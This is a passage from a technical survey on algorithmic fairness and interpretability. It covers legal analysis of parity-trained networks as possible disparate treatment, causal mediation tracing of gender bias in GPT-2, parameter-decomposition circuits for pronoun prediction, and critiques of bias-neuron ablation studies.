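Their network has two readouts on the same last layer. One, $f(x) = w_f \cdot z + b_f$, predicts the target. The other, $g(x) = w_g \cdot z + b_g$, predicts the protected attribute and learns to output values near 0 or 1. The final score adds them:

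$$F(x) = f(x) + a_1\, g(x) + a_2$$

Because both are weighted sums of the same activations, they merge into one:

$$F(x) = (w_f + a_1 w_g) \cdot z + (b_f + a_1 b_g + a_2)$$

The resulting network has the same architecture as an ordinary network with a single readout, so it no longer has a separate component for sex or race that an inspector could find.

The group-gap formula shows what $a_1$ does. To make the average scores equal, it must satisfy

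$$a_1 = -\frac{w_f \cdot (\mu_1 - \mu_0)}{w_g \cdot (\mu_1 - \mu_0)}$$

If $g$ identifies the groups perfectly, the denominator is 1, and $a_1$ is the original gap with its sign reversed. This adds the average gap to the score of each member of the lower-scoring group. Instead of using this shortcut, Lohaus and colleagues searched for the values of $a_1$ and $a_2$ that gave the most accurate decisions while keeping the difference in decision rates within a chosen limit.

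The two-neuron example contains such a merger. The weights (1, −1) compute qualification and (−1, 2) compute the group. With $a_1 = 1$, their sum is (0, 1), the readout that equalised the group averages by adding a point for everyone in group 1. You can't tell from the weights (0, 1) alone that they contain a group predictor.

The researchers then looked for values of $a_1$ and $a_2$ that made the two-readout model copy the decisions of a network trained with the parity penalty. On the "attractive" task, the copy agreed with the original about as well as a second network trained the same way from a different random start. They also recovered the decisions of a network trained without any penalty by subtracting a multiple of the group prediction from the parity-trained network's score, again about as closely as retraining would.

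The researchers used the copy to test whether the same person would have received a different decision in the other group. For each photograph, they replaced the output of $g$ with the median output for the other sex and left everything else unchanged. This changed up to 30% of decisions for the networks closest to parity, and up to 35% with massaging. By comparison, retraining from a different random start changes about 7%.

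On other tasks the test was inconclusive. Parity training for "smiling" reduced the difference in rates only from 15 points to 10, and few decisions depended on the group prediction. The researchers could not tell whether the network was treating the sexes differently.

This is good but indirect evidence of reliance, because the researchers intervened on the copy rather than on the parity-trained network. Two models can agree on nearly every real photograph while computing their answers differently. Erasing the direction for sex inside the original network would have been a more direct test. Still, the close agreement in both directions makes it hard to believe that sex played no part in the original's decisions.

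### Whether this is disparate treatment

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which means harming a group through a rule that looks neutral. A 1991 amendment to Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, forbids employers to use different cutoff scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even to help a disadvantaged group. Lohaus and colleagues argue in three steps that a network can engage in disparate treatment even if it never receives the attribute as an input when it makes decisions, though developers have often assumed otherwise.

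1. Inferring an attribute can count as using it. They cite *Hunt v. Cromartie*, a case in which location served as a proxy for race, and say that a network that works from photographs is an even clearer case.
2. Their two-readout model treats people differently by design. Two people with the same $f(x)$ get different final scores if $g(x)$ places them in different groups. Courts also accept indirect evidence that "similarly situated" people systematically received better treatment.
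3. Networks trained for parity make nearly the same decisions as that model. Since this kind of evidence concerns systematic behaviour, they conclude that the same argument applies to those networks.

The argument depends most on the third step, which works only for populations. Retraining changes some decisions at random, so no one can show that sex decided a particular person's case. Lohaus and colleagues reply that the evidence need not be rigorously statistical, and that a share of changed decisions far above the random level makes it likely that particular people lost out.

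Lohaus and colleagues also describe a possible defence. The argument depends on people with equal $f(x)$ being similarly situated, but $f$ was trained on past labels. If those labels were biased, as in the example of the managers' half point, equal scores don't mean equal merit, and the correction may only undo an earlier wrong. They expect this defence to succeed only in very narrow circumstances.

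When Lohaus and colleagues wrote in 2022, legal scholars disagreed about when using a protected attribute counts as disparate treatment. Kroll and colleagues argued that building fairness in during training was the safest course and less likely to count as disparate treatment than adjusting scores by race afterwards. Hellman argued that because disparate treatment depends on intent, using a protected attribute at the moment of decision can sometimes be acceptable. Bent took the stricter view that combining racial data with any fairness constraint shows an intent to treat races differently, even if the data are used only in training. Lohaus and colleagues take a position between Kroll's and Bent's, that the answer depends on each system and its data.

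Their claim covers only some methods on some datasets, in areas where the doctrine applies, such as employment, education and housing. They think many other fairness constraints are probably lawful, including those that equalise error rates instead of outcomes, and note that EU law leaves more room for correcting indirect discrimination. The problem is worst when the original gap is large and the developer enforces parity strictly, which is also when a correction would equalise outcomes the most. They therefore call for legal reform to explicitly permit such methods.

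## Tracing a gendered prediction through components and weights

The group-gap formula covers only a network's last step, but a gendered prediction in a language model can start many layers earlier. Researchers borrowed a method from causal inference to find which neurons and attention heads contribute to it.

Suppose a drug gives some patients headaches, which they treat with aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug then affects the disease both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin. Causal mediation analysis separates these two effects. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied it to gender bias in language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. An edit to the prompt corresponds to the drug, and a component of the network, such as a neuron, corresponds to the aspirin and is called the mediator.

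### Total, direct and indirect effects

Vig and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. One of their examples goes like this:

1. Run the prompt "The nurse said that" and record the odds of "he" against "she". GPT-2 gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so the odds were 0.14.
2. Replace "nurse" with "man", run the prompt again and save the activations. "He" now got 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, for odds of 13.1.
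3. Run the "nurse" prompt once more, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the "man" run. Let the rest of the network compute as usual.
4. Compare the new odds with those from the first run.

Write $y(u, z)$ for the odds when the prompt is $u$ and the chosen component has activation $z$. Let $u$ be the "nurse" prompt, $u'$ the "man" prompt, and $z_u$ and $z_{u'}$ the component's activations in the two runs. The three effects are

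$$\text{total} = \frac{y(u', z_{u'})}{y(u, z_u)} - 1, \qquad \text{direct} = \frac{y(u', z_u)}{y(u, z_u)} - 1, \qquad \text{indirect} = \frac{y(u, z_{u'})}{y(u, z_u)} - 1$$

The total effect here is about 93. The direct effect comes from changing the word while holding the component at its old value, and the indirect effect comes from changing the component while keeping the word. For example, if changing one neuron this way raised the odds from 0.14 to 0.21, its indirect effect would be 0.5.

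Researchers who study people never see the same patient both with and without the drug, and the same missing comparison limited Silva's work on counterfactual fairness. But researchers can run a network on both versions of a prompt, so they can measure all three quantities. The swap is also more selective than fixing a neuron at its average, because it changes only what differs between the two prompts.

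### Neurons and attention heads in GPT-2

To test neurons, Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions and swapped activations at the position of the profession word. They replaced professions stereotyped as female with "man" and those stereotyped as male with "woman", so a positive effect always means a shift against the stereotype.

In GPT-2 small, swapping about 4% of the neurons had as much effect as swapping all of them. Of those neurons, 57% were in the word embeddings and the first layer. Swapping more neurons changed the effect little, and many of the additional neurons reduced it.

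For attention heads, the researchers used harder sentences from the WinoBias test, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" implies that she is the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and applied only the resulting attention weights, which set how much a head draws on each earlier word, to the original sentence. Ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matched the effect of all 144, and the first six selected were in layers 4 and 5, in the middle of the network. One of the strongest heads attended to the person who fitted the stereotype, and another to the person who didn't.

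They repeated the measurements in five sizes of GPT-2 and in a copy with random weights:

| Model | Parameters | Total effect, WinoBias | Total effect, professions | Sum of single-neuron effects, professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, random weights | 117 million | 0.07 | 0.12 | not given |
| Distilled | 82 million | 0.12 | 130.9 | 6.8 |
| Small | 117 million | 0.25 | 112.3 | 4.0 |
| Medium | 345 million | 0.77 | 116.0 | 3.5 |
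| Large | 774 million | 0.75 | 96.9 | 2.1 |
| XL | 1,558 million | 1.05 | 225.2 | 2.9 |

The copy with random weights showed almost no effect, so training produced the association. On WinoBias, the effect mostly grew with model size. On the professions, it did not rise steadily with size, although the largest model had by far the largest effect.

Vig and colleagues also report that GPT-2 small's effect was 129 for professions stereotyped as female and 15 for those stereotyped as male, and they suggest that society views women's professions more narrowly. The labels may be swapped. Their list has more than four times as many male-stereotyped professions, so the average across all professions would be about 35, not 112. Swapping the labels would make it about 109.

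### Why later studies found other layers

*What Changed?* (2022) also found the neuron effects concentrated in the embeddings and the first layer, but the layers containing the most important heads varied by model.

In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) searched GPT-2 small again for important heads, using three techniques. Five heads appeared in all three top-ten lists, which is good agreement. But the heads were mostly in the final layers, whereas Vig and colleagues had found them in the middle. Chintam and colleagues attributed the difference to their use of the professions sentences instead of WinoBias.

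They also fine-tuned selected heads on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. On CrowS-Pairs, a test that pairs more and less stereotypical sentences, training the located heads improved the score by 3.5% to 4.8%, while training ten random heads didn't help. On WinoBias, training the located heads improved the score by 0.9% to 1.4%, less than the 1.9% from training random heads.

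Other contrasts point to different layers. *It's How You Ask* compares prompts that make the same request in wording associated with women or with men. Swapping activations between the two versions shifted the output most in layers 0 to 7. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests models that answer questions about photographs. It asks whether a photo shows a person of a given gender and occupation, changes the gender in the question, and condenses each layer's activations at the last token into one number. Early layers carried almost none of the effect and deep layers carried most of it, though layer 31's share ranged from 58.4% to 96.3% depending on how the activations were condensed.

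Some of this disagreement probably comes from where in the sentence the researchers looked. A swap at "nurse" is likely to matter most in early layers, before attention heads copy the gender information to other positions, while a swap at the last word can matter only after that information arrives there. Vig and colleagues swapped neurons at the profession, whereas Chintam and colleagues worked at the end of the sentence and the photograph study used the last token, so the early and late findings may describe two stages of the same route.

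The choice of contrast also affects what kind of gender information the method finds. Replacing "nurse" with "man" swaps a stereotypically female word for one that is male by definition. If a neuron is inactive for "nurse" but fires strongly for "man", copying its activation into the "nurse" run could push the model towards "he". The neuron would then have a large indirect effect even though it did not contribute to the original preference for "she". To test whether a neuron carries the stereotype about nurses, a researcher would also have to remove its activation from the "nurse" run and see whether the preference weakens.

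When Vig and colleagues used "person" as the replacement and measured the odds of "they", the total effects in the four smaller models fell to between 7.5 and 12.5. In GPT-2 medium, the effect was also spread much more evenly over the layers, so a researcher who had started with this contrast would not have reported that a few early neurons carry gender bias. Vig and colleagues concluded that the model had not learned a distinct representation of gender-neutral reference.

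### Effects that do not add up

In the table above, the single-neuron effects in GPT-2 small add up to 4.0, but swapping all the neurons together gives an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues describe the neurons as working synergistically. Part of the difference may be arithmetic. If ten neurons each double the odds, each has an indirect effect of 1, and the sum is 10. If the doublings compound, swapping all ten multiplies the odds by 1,024, an effect of 1,023. On a logarithmic scale, the ten effects would add up to the combined effect. However, Vig and colleagues got similar results with several other measures.

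The separate effects of attention heads came much closer to adding up to their joint effect, with a difference of at most 11.3% on WinoBias. The direct and indirect effects also added up to roughly the total effect, which isn't guaranteed in a nonlinear network.

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, looked for sets of components that have a large effect together. They used the same data and GPT-2 models as Vig and colleagues, plus some newer models. Their algorithm gives every component a setting between "keep" and "swap", adjusts all the settings at once, and gradually forces each to one end. For heads in GPT-2 small, the sets it found were only slightly better than those found by ranking heads by their separate effects. But in Llama-3.2-1B, with 40% of the heads swapped, the effect on WinoBias was 2.75 for the algorithm's set and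 0.42 for the set chosen by ranking.

Swapping at most 15% of GPT-2 small's neurons produced an effect of 8,654, compared with about 112 from changing the whole word. In GPT-2 medium, swapping at most 5% of the neurons produced an effect of 68 million.

A partial swap can therefore push a model further towards "he" than the word "man" does, probably because it combines some activations from "nurse" with others from "man", a mixture that may not occur with any actual prompt. These neurons can control the pronoun, but their very large effect doesn't measure how much they contribute when GPT-2 processes ordinary text. The same doubt applies, more weakly, to swapping a single neuron.

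The search method also affected which layers the selected neurons came from. In GPT-2 medium, Yan and colleagues' algorithm selected more neurons from the first layer, while choosing neurons by their individual effects selected more from later layers.

### From activations to weights

Swapping activations can identify a component that carries gender, but the activation is a result of weights, and someone who wants to change the model permanently has to change those. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed a method for tracing a prediction through the weights themselves. It belongs to a family called parameter decomposition, which splits each weight matrix $W$ into a sum of simple pieces:

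$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

For an input $x$, piece $c$ contributes $(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$ to the output. The dot product measures how far $x$ points along the direction $v_c$, and the piece writes that much of the direction $u_c$. An MLP neuron does something similar, but these pieces need not correspond to neurons or heads. There can also be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for overlapping features.

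A matrix has endless decompositions of this kind, just as a number has endless ways of being a sum. Bushnaq and colleagues train the pieces so that they add up to the original weights and so that as few as possible matter for any one input. A second network estimates each piece's causal importance $g_c$ at each word, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). The researchers then multiply every piece by a mask $m_c$:

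$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

A piece with importance 1 has to stay at full strength, while a piece with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. If the importances are right, the output should stay the same for every permitted combination of strengths.

The researchers can't test every combination of mask strengths, so they use three kinds of mask. The simplest sets each mask equal to the importance, which switches off everything supposedly unnecessary. Random masks use strengths drawn at random from the permitted range. For adversarial masks, an optimiser searches that range for the strengths that damage the output most.

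*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), the web version of the same study, explains that the adversarial test is necessary because two pieces may be removable together but not separately. Suppose one piece raises the score of "his" by 5 points and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a researcher who tries only that would call both irrelevant. An optimiser can remove just one, which changes the score and shows that the model depends on them.

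### "The princess lost her crown"

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters into pieces, about 10,000 of which are in use. One case study uses the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To do that, it has to predict a pronoun and retain the information that the person is a princess.

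The researchers searched for the smallest set of pieces that keeps "her" likely at that point, testing candidates with random and adversarial masks, and ended up with 150 pieces. They then graphed how strongly each piece influences the later ones, based on how much a small change in one affects the next. Two pathways contribute most to "her".

The first path begins at "princess". Pieces in the first layer's MLP read the word's embedding and write something like "female" into the residual stream. One of these pieces is polysemantic: it responds to female names and text about women, but also to unrelated contexts, perhaps scientific ones in particular. In the last layer, attention copies the information from "princess" to "lost", where a final piece raises the score of "her". Removing that final piece from the full model changed the top prediction to "his".

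The pieces that direct this attention are active on almost every word and appear to copy information from the previous word, whatever it is. The model therefore carries gender here through a general-purpose copying mechanism rather than one specific to gender, and disabling that mechanism would damage much else that the model does.

The second pathway begins at "lost". Pieces in the early MLP respond to verbs and feed two pieces in the third layer's MLP, which raise the scores of pronouns that could follow a verb. This pathway has no apparent connection with gender. Together, the two pathways lead the model to predict a feminine pronoun.

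The researchers repeated the analysis with "The prince lost his crown". The model gave "his" a probability of 0.512, and the graph had 160 pieces. It shared 95 of the princess graph's 150 pieces at the same positions, including the verb pathway but not the pieces that carry "female". The corresponding pieces for "prince" were less specific, firing in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones.

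Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model defaults to male pronouns unless something contradicts them. The prediction changed to "his" after they removed the "female" component, which fits this idea. If the idea holds more widely, part of the model's gender bias would have no "male" component, because it would consist of what the model does when information about gender is missing. The evidence so far comes from a few very similar sentences in one small model.

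### What the graph leaves out

The masks show how complete these graphs are. The researchers also looked for the smallest set of pieces that works under the simplest mask, without random or adversarial testing. For "princess", they found a graph of only six pieces.

| Graph | Full model | Other pieces off | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Princess", 150 pieces | 0.586 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
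| "Princess", 6 pieces | 0.586 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| "Prince", 160 pieces | 0.512 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

The 150-piece graph predicts "her" with near certainty when everything else is off. The full model was far less certain, so the missing pieces evidently included some that favour other words, and leaving them out makes the prediction look more settled than it is. Under adversarial masks, the probability falls to 0.443, which shows that some pieces outside the graph affect the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the graph doesn't capture all the relevant computation.

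The six-piece graph consists almost exactly of the main pieces in the two pathways. It even predicts "her" for "The lady lost", a sentence not used to choose it. Without the adversarial test, a researcher could easily have concluded that six pieces explain the prediction. Those six are enough to produce "her", but the model normally uses many more, and the others can override them. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem in a large share of earlier research that identified small subnetworks by masking. It probably also affects the finding that ten heads or 4% of neurons reproduce an effect in GPT-2, since that shows only that they are enough under one swap.

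Whether the method works on larger models is in dispute. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tested it on one weight matrix in each of three models. An AI judge saw four texts on which a piece was active and one text from another piece, and had to pick the odd one out. Chance accuracy was 20%. With pieces from Bushnaq and colleagues' method, the judge was right 37% of the time on GPT-2 small, 20% on Gemma-2-2B and 22% on Qwen-3-8B. With Cao and colleagues' own method, which ties each piece to a feature in the activations, it was right between 57% and 68% of the time. Cao and colleagues were comparing a rival method with their own, and they didn't study gender. Still, the princess graph comes from a model about a hundredth the size of Qwen-3-8B, and graphs for larger models may need different pieces.

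### "Nurse" and "princess"

Predicting "her" for a princess follows from the meaning of the word, but predicting "she" for a nurse follows from a stereotype or, more charitably, from the fact that most nurses are women. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) argues for removing stereotypical cues while keeping factual gender, which requires telling the two apart. Factual gender is especially important in languages such as German and Czech, where many words change with gender.

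The strength of a model's pronoun preference alone isn't enough to measure gender bias. In Vig and colleagues' example, GPT-2 favoured "she" over "he" by about 7 to 1 after "nurse". After "woman", which specifies the gender, the ratio ranged from 2.5 to 45 across their templates.

The route through the network may not be enough to tell a stereotype from a definition either. Bushnaq and colleagues did not trace "nurse" in this case study, but one of the pieces that carry "female" from "princess" also responds to words merely associated with women. If "nurse" activates it too, the graphs for the two words could look nearly the same, and weakening that piece to remove the stereotype would also make the model worse at referring to princesses. If the words use different pieces, an engineer could change one and leave the other alone, but could not tell from the graphs which of the two was the stereotype.

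One could instead compare how the predictions respond to context. A model should stop predicting "she" for a particular nurse once the text refers to that nurse as "he". *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of conflict in newer models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. In one example, a text refers to a technician as "they", mentions a customer as "she", and then returns to the technician. The correct pronoun is "they", the most recent one is "she", and the stereotypical one is "he".

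For each of these three explanations, they looked for directions in the residual stream that, when swapped between two texts, changed the answer as that explanation predicts. They found directions for all three, and a mixture of the three accounted for 91% to 99.5% of the models' answers. The directions for the most recent pronoun were clearly separate, while those for the stated pronoun and the stereotype overlapped and behaved much alike. The attention heads showed a similar pattern, with the stated-pronoun and stereotype explanations relying on a shared route that retrieves an occupation and its pronoun as a unit.

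A model may therefore use much the same mechanism to repeat the "they" already given for a particular technician and to default to "he" for technicians in general. Disabling that mechanism to remove the stereotype could make the model worse at using the pronoun a person has been given.

Tracing can show whether two predictions rely on the same parts of the model, and so whether changing one is likely to disturb the other. It can't show that linking "nurse" with "she" is a stereotype while linking "princess" with "her" is not, because that depends on what the words mean and how people use the output. Vig and colleagues got this information from crowdsourced ratings of how far each word's gender came from its definition or from a stereotype, and they left words defined as female, such as "nun" and "waitress", out of their totals.

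## Neurons labelled as bias neurons, and what switching them off does

Several research groups have published lists of "bias neurons" in language models, often reporting that switching off a few of them makes the model fairer. What earns a neuron the label varies from study to study. Take the sentence "Women are always too sensitive about things". Researchers might call a neuron a bias neuron because:

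- it fires on text about women, including "Women won both relay races"
- it fires on stereotyped text, such as the sentence above, but not on neutral sentences about women
- it changes the gap between two answers: when a model fills in the blank in "___ are always too sensitive about things", the neuron makes "Women" more likely relative to "Men"

A neuron that fires on text about women encodes gender, but the model's output may not depend on it. A neuron that fires on stereotyped text is harder to interpret, because a model needs something like it to detect a sexist sentence and generate an objection, so switching it off could make the model more biased. A neuron's activity is evidence of bias only if it affects the gap, and even then it could be widening the gap or narrowing it.

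### Two early methods

Early work relied on looser evidence. In *InsideBias*, Serna, Peña and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell men from women in photographs of faces. Some networks got 90% of their training images from one of three broad ethnic groups, and others got equal numbers from each. In each layer, the researchers took the highest average activation of any filter (a neuron applied across the whole image) for each group, then divided the lowest group's value by the highest group's. In the last convolutional layer, this ratio was 0.69 to 0.90 for the unbalanced networks and 0.93 and 0.99 for the balanced ones. The test used only 15 photographs, and the networks classified them all correctly with near-total confidence. The gap between 0.90 and 0.93 is small for a sample of that size. The researchers also did not switch any neurons off, so the ratio shows only that a layer responds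 differently to different groups.

*FairNeuron* (Gao, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) studied small networks that made decisions from personal records. The researchers reasoned that a biased network gives too much weight to features such as race along particular routes. To find the route for each person in the training data, they worked back from the output to the neurons and connections that contributed most to it. They labelled rarely used routes as biased, then retrained the network on the records that activated those routes, randomly switching off neurons during retraining.

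On COMPAS, a set of US records used to predict reoffending, the gap between racial groups' rates of positive decisions fell from 0.341 to 0.013. When the researchers picked the same number of people at random instead, the gap fell only to 0.325, so the choice of people mattered. But a rare route may just belong to an unusual person, and the method includes no test of whether the route is related to race. Accuracy also rose from 62.1% to 79.9%, so retraining changed more than the network's use of race.

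### Scoring neurons by when they fire

*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2026) compares two ways of finding bias neurons in current language models. Both start from CrowS-Pairs, a collection of pairs of sentences that differ mainly in which group they mention. The original collection has 1,508 English pairs covering nine kinds of bias. The sentence about sensitive women comes from one of these pairs, and the other sentence in the pair makes the same claim about men.

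The first method, activation probability entropy, looks only at when a neuron fires. Other researchers had used it to find neurons that specialise in one language. For each condition $b$, such as gender-biased text, age-biased text or neutral text, it measures the share of texts $p_b$ on which the neuron's activation is above zero. It then rescales these shares so that they add up to 1 and calculates their entropy:

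$$p'_b = \frac{p_b}{\sum_c p_c}, \qquad H = -\sum_b p'_b \ln p'_b$$

Entropy is highest when a neuron fires equally often in every condition. With three conditions, a neuron that fires on 60% of the texts in each has the maximum entropy, 1.10. A neuron that fires on 90% of gender-biased texts and 5% of the texts in each of the other two conditions has an entropy of 0.39. Gamboa and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, then selected those that fired most often on biased text.

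This method can't distinguish neurons that respond to stereotypes from neurons that respond to any mention of a group, because the biased texts came only from the stereotyped half of CrowS-Pairs. A neuron that fires on every mention of disability would be labelled a bias neuron. The neutral texts came from Wikipedia, so a neuron that responds to blunt opinions could be labelled one too, and Gamboa and colleagues acknowledge the difference in style. The method also tends to reject neurons that contribute to several kinds of bias, because firing in many conditions raises their entropy.

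### Scoring neurons by their effect on the gap

The second method, integrated gap gradients, comes from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is in the Neurons*. It measures a neuron's effect on the difference between two answers. Suppose the neuron's normal activation on a prompt is $w$. Let $G(a)$ be the probability of the stereotyped answer minus the probability of the other answer when the neuron's activation is $a$. The method raises the activation from zero to $w$ in $m$ small steps and adds up the slope of the gap at each step:

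$$\text{score} = w \int_0^1 G'(\alpha w)\, d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{w}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} G'\!\left(\frac{k}{m}\, w\right)$$

Both studies used 20 steps. Adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change, so the score equals $G(w) - G(0)$, apart from approximation error. If the gap is 0.30 normally and 0.22 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.08. The score therefore predicts the effect of switching off that one neuron, but not the effect of switching off hundreds together, because individual effects need not add up, as Vig and colleagues found in GPT-2.

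Gamboa and colleagues used the signed formula above. Liu and colleagues took the absolute value of the gap, which changes the set of neurons that count as bias neurons. Suppose a model prefers "Men" by 0.10 for the sentence about sensitivity, and a neuron reduces that preference to 0.05. The signed version gives the neuron a score of +0.05 because it pushes towards the stereotype, while the absolute version gives it −0.05 because it brings the two answers closer together.

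*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) raises two further problems with the method. In deep models, later layers can transform or suppress what a single early neuron contributes, so early neurons get low scores. The method also compares only the pairs that someone chose. Liu and colleagues, for example, compared "driver" with "doctor" and "waiter" with "lawyer", but not "driver" with "waiter".

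Liu and colleagues tested the neurons they selected more thoroughly than most later studies did. They worked with BERT, the related model RoBERTa, and FairBERTa, a version of RoBERTa trained to be less biased. A typical prompt was "The Gender of this lonely person is", followed by a blank. For gender and negative adjectives in FairBERTa, switching off these neurons shrank the gap by 23%, and doubling their activations widened it by 29%. Changing the same number of randomly chosen neurons made little difference.

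They also ran StereoSet, a test that gives the model a stereotyped sentence, an anti-stereotyped one and a meaningless one, such as "Girls tend to be more fish than boys". The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotyped sentence to the anti-stereotyped one, so 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful sentence to the meaningless one. For comparison, the researchers also switched off every neuron that strongly affected either answer on its own, regardless of its effect on the gap.

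| Neurons switched off in BERT | Stereotype score (ideal 50) | Language score (ideal 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.93 | 87.29 |
| Those that widen the gap | 52.78 | 86.64 |
| Those that affect either answer | 51.01 | 31.47 |

Switching off neurons that affected either answer brought the stereotype score closest to 50, but it severely damaged the model. A neuron that detects that the blank needs a gender would raise the probabilities of "male" and "female" equally. It would score highly for each answer and zero for the difference between them, but the model needs it to work properly.

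Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, turned CrowS-Pairs sentences into 1,018 stereotypes, such as "young people lack work ethic". They replaced the stereotyped group with a blank and scored neurons in BERT models only by how much they led the model to fill it with that group. They found an average of 1.3 to 2.5 such neurons per stereotype in the four original models. Switching these neurons off made the stereotyped answer less likely and had a smaller effect on stereotypes of other kinds.

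But a stereotyped answer can become less likely without the model becoming less biased. Suppose BERT gives "young people" a probability of 0.10 and "old people" 0.04, and after the change gives them 0.05 and 0.02. By the measure Voria and colleagues used, the stereotype has weakened, yet BERT still rates "young people" 2.5 times as likely as "old people".

### Five hundred neurons in three models

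Gamboa and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Olmo-3-7B in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. They tested for seven kinds of bias: gender, sexual orientation, religion, age, nationality, disability and socioeconomic status. For the gradient method, they set the 500 highest-scoring neurons to zero, which is roughly 0.1% of the about 458,000 MLP neurons in Llama.

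They measured the result with a different test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). One of its questions describes a straight man and a gay man at a doctor's office and asks which of them is sick because of AIDS. The model can choose either man or "unknown". The text gives no clue, so "unknown" is correct. BBQ also has versions in which the text does supply the answer, but the researchers used the score for ambiguous questions:

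$$s = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \left( 2\,\frac{n_{\text{stereotyped}}}{n_{\text{not unknown}}} - 1 \right)$$

The score is 1 if the model always gives the stereotyped answer and −1 if it always gives the opposite one. Each table cell shows the score before and after switching off the gradient-selected neurons.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.47 to 0.07 | 0.60 to 0.47 | 0.39 to 0.29 |
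| English | 0.37 to 0.05 | 0.54 to 0.48 | 0.40 to 0.36 |
| Chinese | 0.62 to 0.12 | 0.62 to 0.46 | 0.38 to 0.21 |
| German | 0.21 to −0.01 | 0.58 to 0.37 | 0.55 to 0.52 |
| Filipino | 0.34 to 0.00 | 0.58 to 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.18 |

Overall, the score fell by 85% in Llama, 22% in Gemma and 26% in Olmo. Switching off the entropy-selected neurons lowered the score by only 20%, 1% and 5%, and raised Llama's German score from 0.21 to 0.30. The differences between languages are hard to interpret because the German questions cover only gender and the Filipino ones only gender and sexual orientation.

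### What a lower BBQ score means

The score can fall without any change in the model's preference between the two people. On an ambiguous question, accuracy is the share of "unknown" answers, so $1 - \text{accuracy}$ is the share of questions on which the model picks a person. If every answer is one of the three options and there are $N$ questions, the formula simplifies to

$$s = \frac{n_{\text{stereotyped}} - n_{\text{opposite}}}{N}$$

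Here are four ways a model could answer 100 questions:

| Behaviour | Stereotyped | Opposite | Unknown | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 48 | 12 | 40 | 0.36 |
| Says "unknown" more often | 16 | 4 | 80 | 0.12 |
| Has a weaker preference | 36 | 24 | 40 | 0.12 |
| Guesses at random | 33 | 33 | 34 | 0 |

A model that answers "unknown" more often still picks the stereotyped person in 80% of the cases where it picks anyone. That is an improvement on these questions, where "unknown" is correct, but the stereotype could reappear in a task that forces a choice. A model that guesses at random also gets a perfect bias score. Gamboa and colleagues don't report how often the models answered "unknown" before and after the neurons were switched off, so their results fit more than one of these explanations.

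The choice of stereotypes makes this problem worse. The score is a weighted average over the 150 stereotypes on which each model was initially most biased, with the most biased weighted most heavily. This makes sense for studying strong biases, but scores chosen for being high have more room to fall than to rise, so almost anything that disrupts the model could lower them.

Gamboa and colleagues did not run a control with random neurons, which a study like this needs. The entropy-selected neurons are a partial substitute. They outnumbered the gradient-selected neurons (averaging 747 to 1,691 for each kind of bias, depending on the model), yet switching them off did less, so the number of neurons alone doesn't explain the result. But most of the gradient-selected neurons were in the last layers, where a neuron can affect the answer most directly. A fairer comparison would use 500 random neurons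 from the same layers with similar activations. The researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds and got nearly identical scores, which shows that the result is stable but not that the effect is specific to these neurons.

They also tested the models' general ability with exam-style questions in the four languages. Accuracy fell from 53.5% to 43.2% in Llama, from 57.1% to 52.7% in Gemma and from 41.0% to 39.5% in Olmo. Llama, which lost the most accuracy, also had by far the largest fall in bias.

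A rough calculation suggests that damage doesn't explain the whole fall in Llama's bias score. If guessing gives 25% on the exam questions, Llama kept about 64% of its margin over guessing. If it had started guessing on the other 36% of BBQ questions and answered the rest as before, its bias score would have fallen from 0.47 to about 0.30, but it fell to 0.07. The remaining drop must come from something else, such as a weaker preference for stereotyped answers or more use of "unknown". Olmo's bias score fell less, by 26%, but that result is easier to trust because the model lost only 1.5 points in ability.

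When the researchers ran the gradient method separately for each language, any two languages shared between 6.6% and 30.6% of their 500 neurons. English and Chinese shared the most in each model. Even 6.6% is well above chance, since two random sets of 500 from Llama's last two layers would share less than 2%. But searching only in English would miss most of the neurons the method finds in the other languages.

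The neurons labelled for different kinds of bias overlapped more, by 11.4% to 80.8%. Gamboa and colleagues suggest that gender, nationality and class biases are central to how models handle bias in general. The overlap could also come from the task, because in every prompt the model has to fill a blank with the name of a group, and some neurons may help with that whichever group it is.

### Neurons that respond to a change of group

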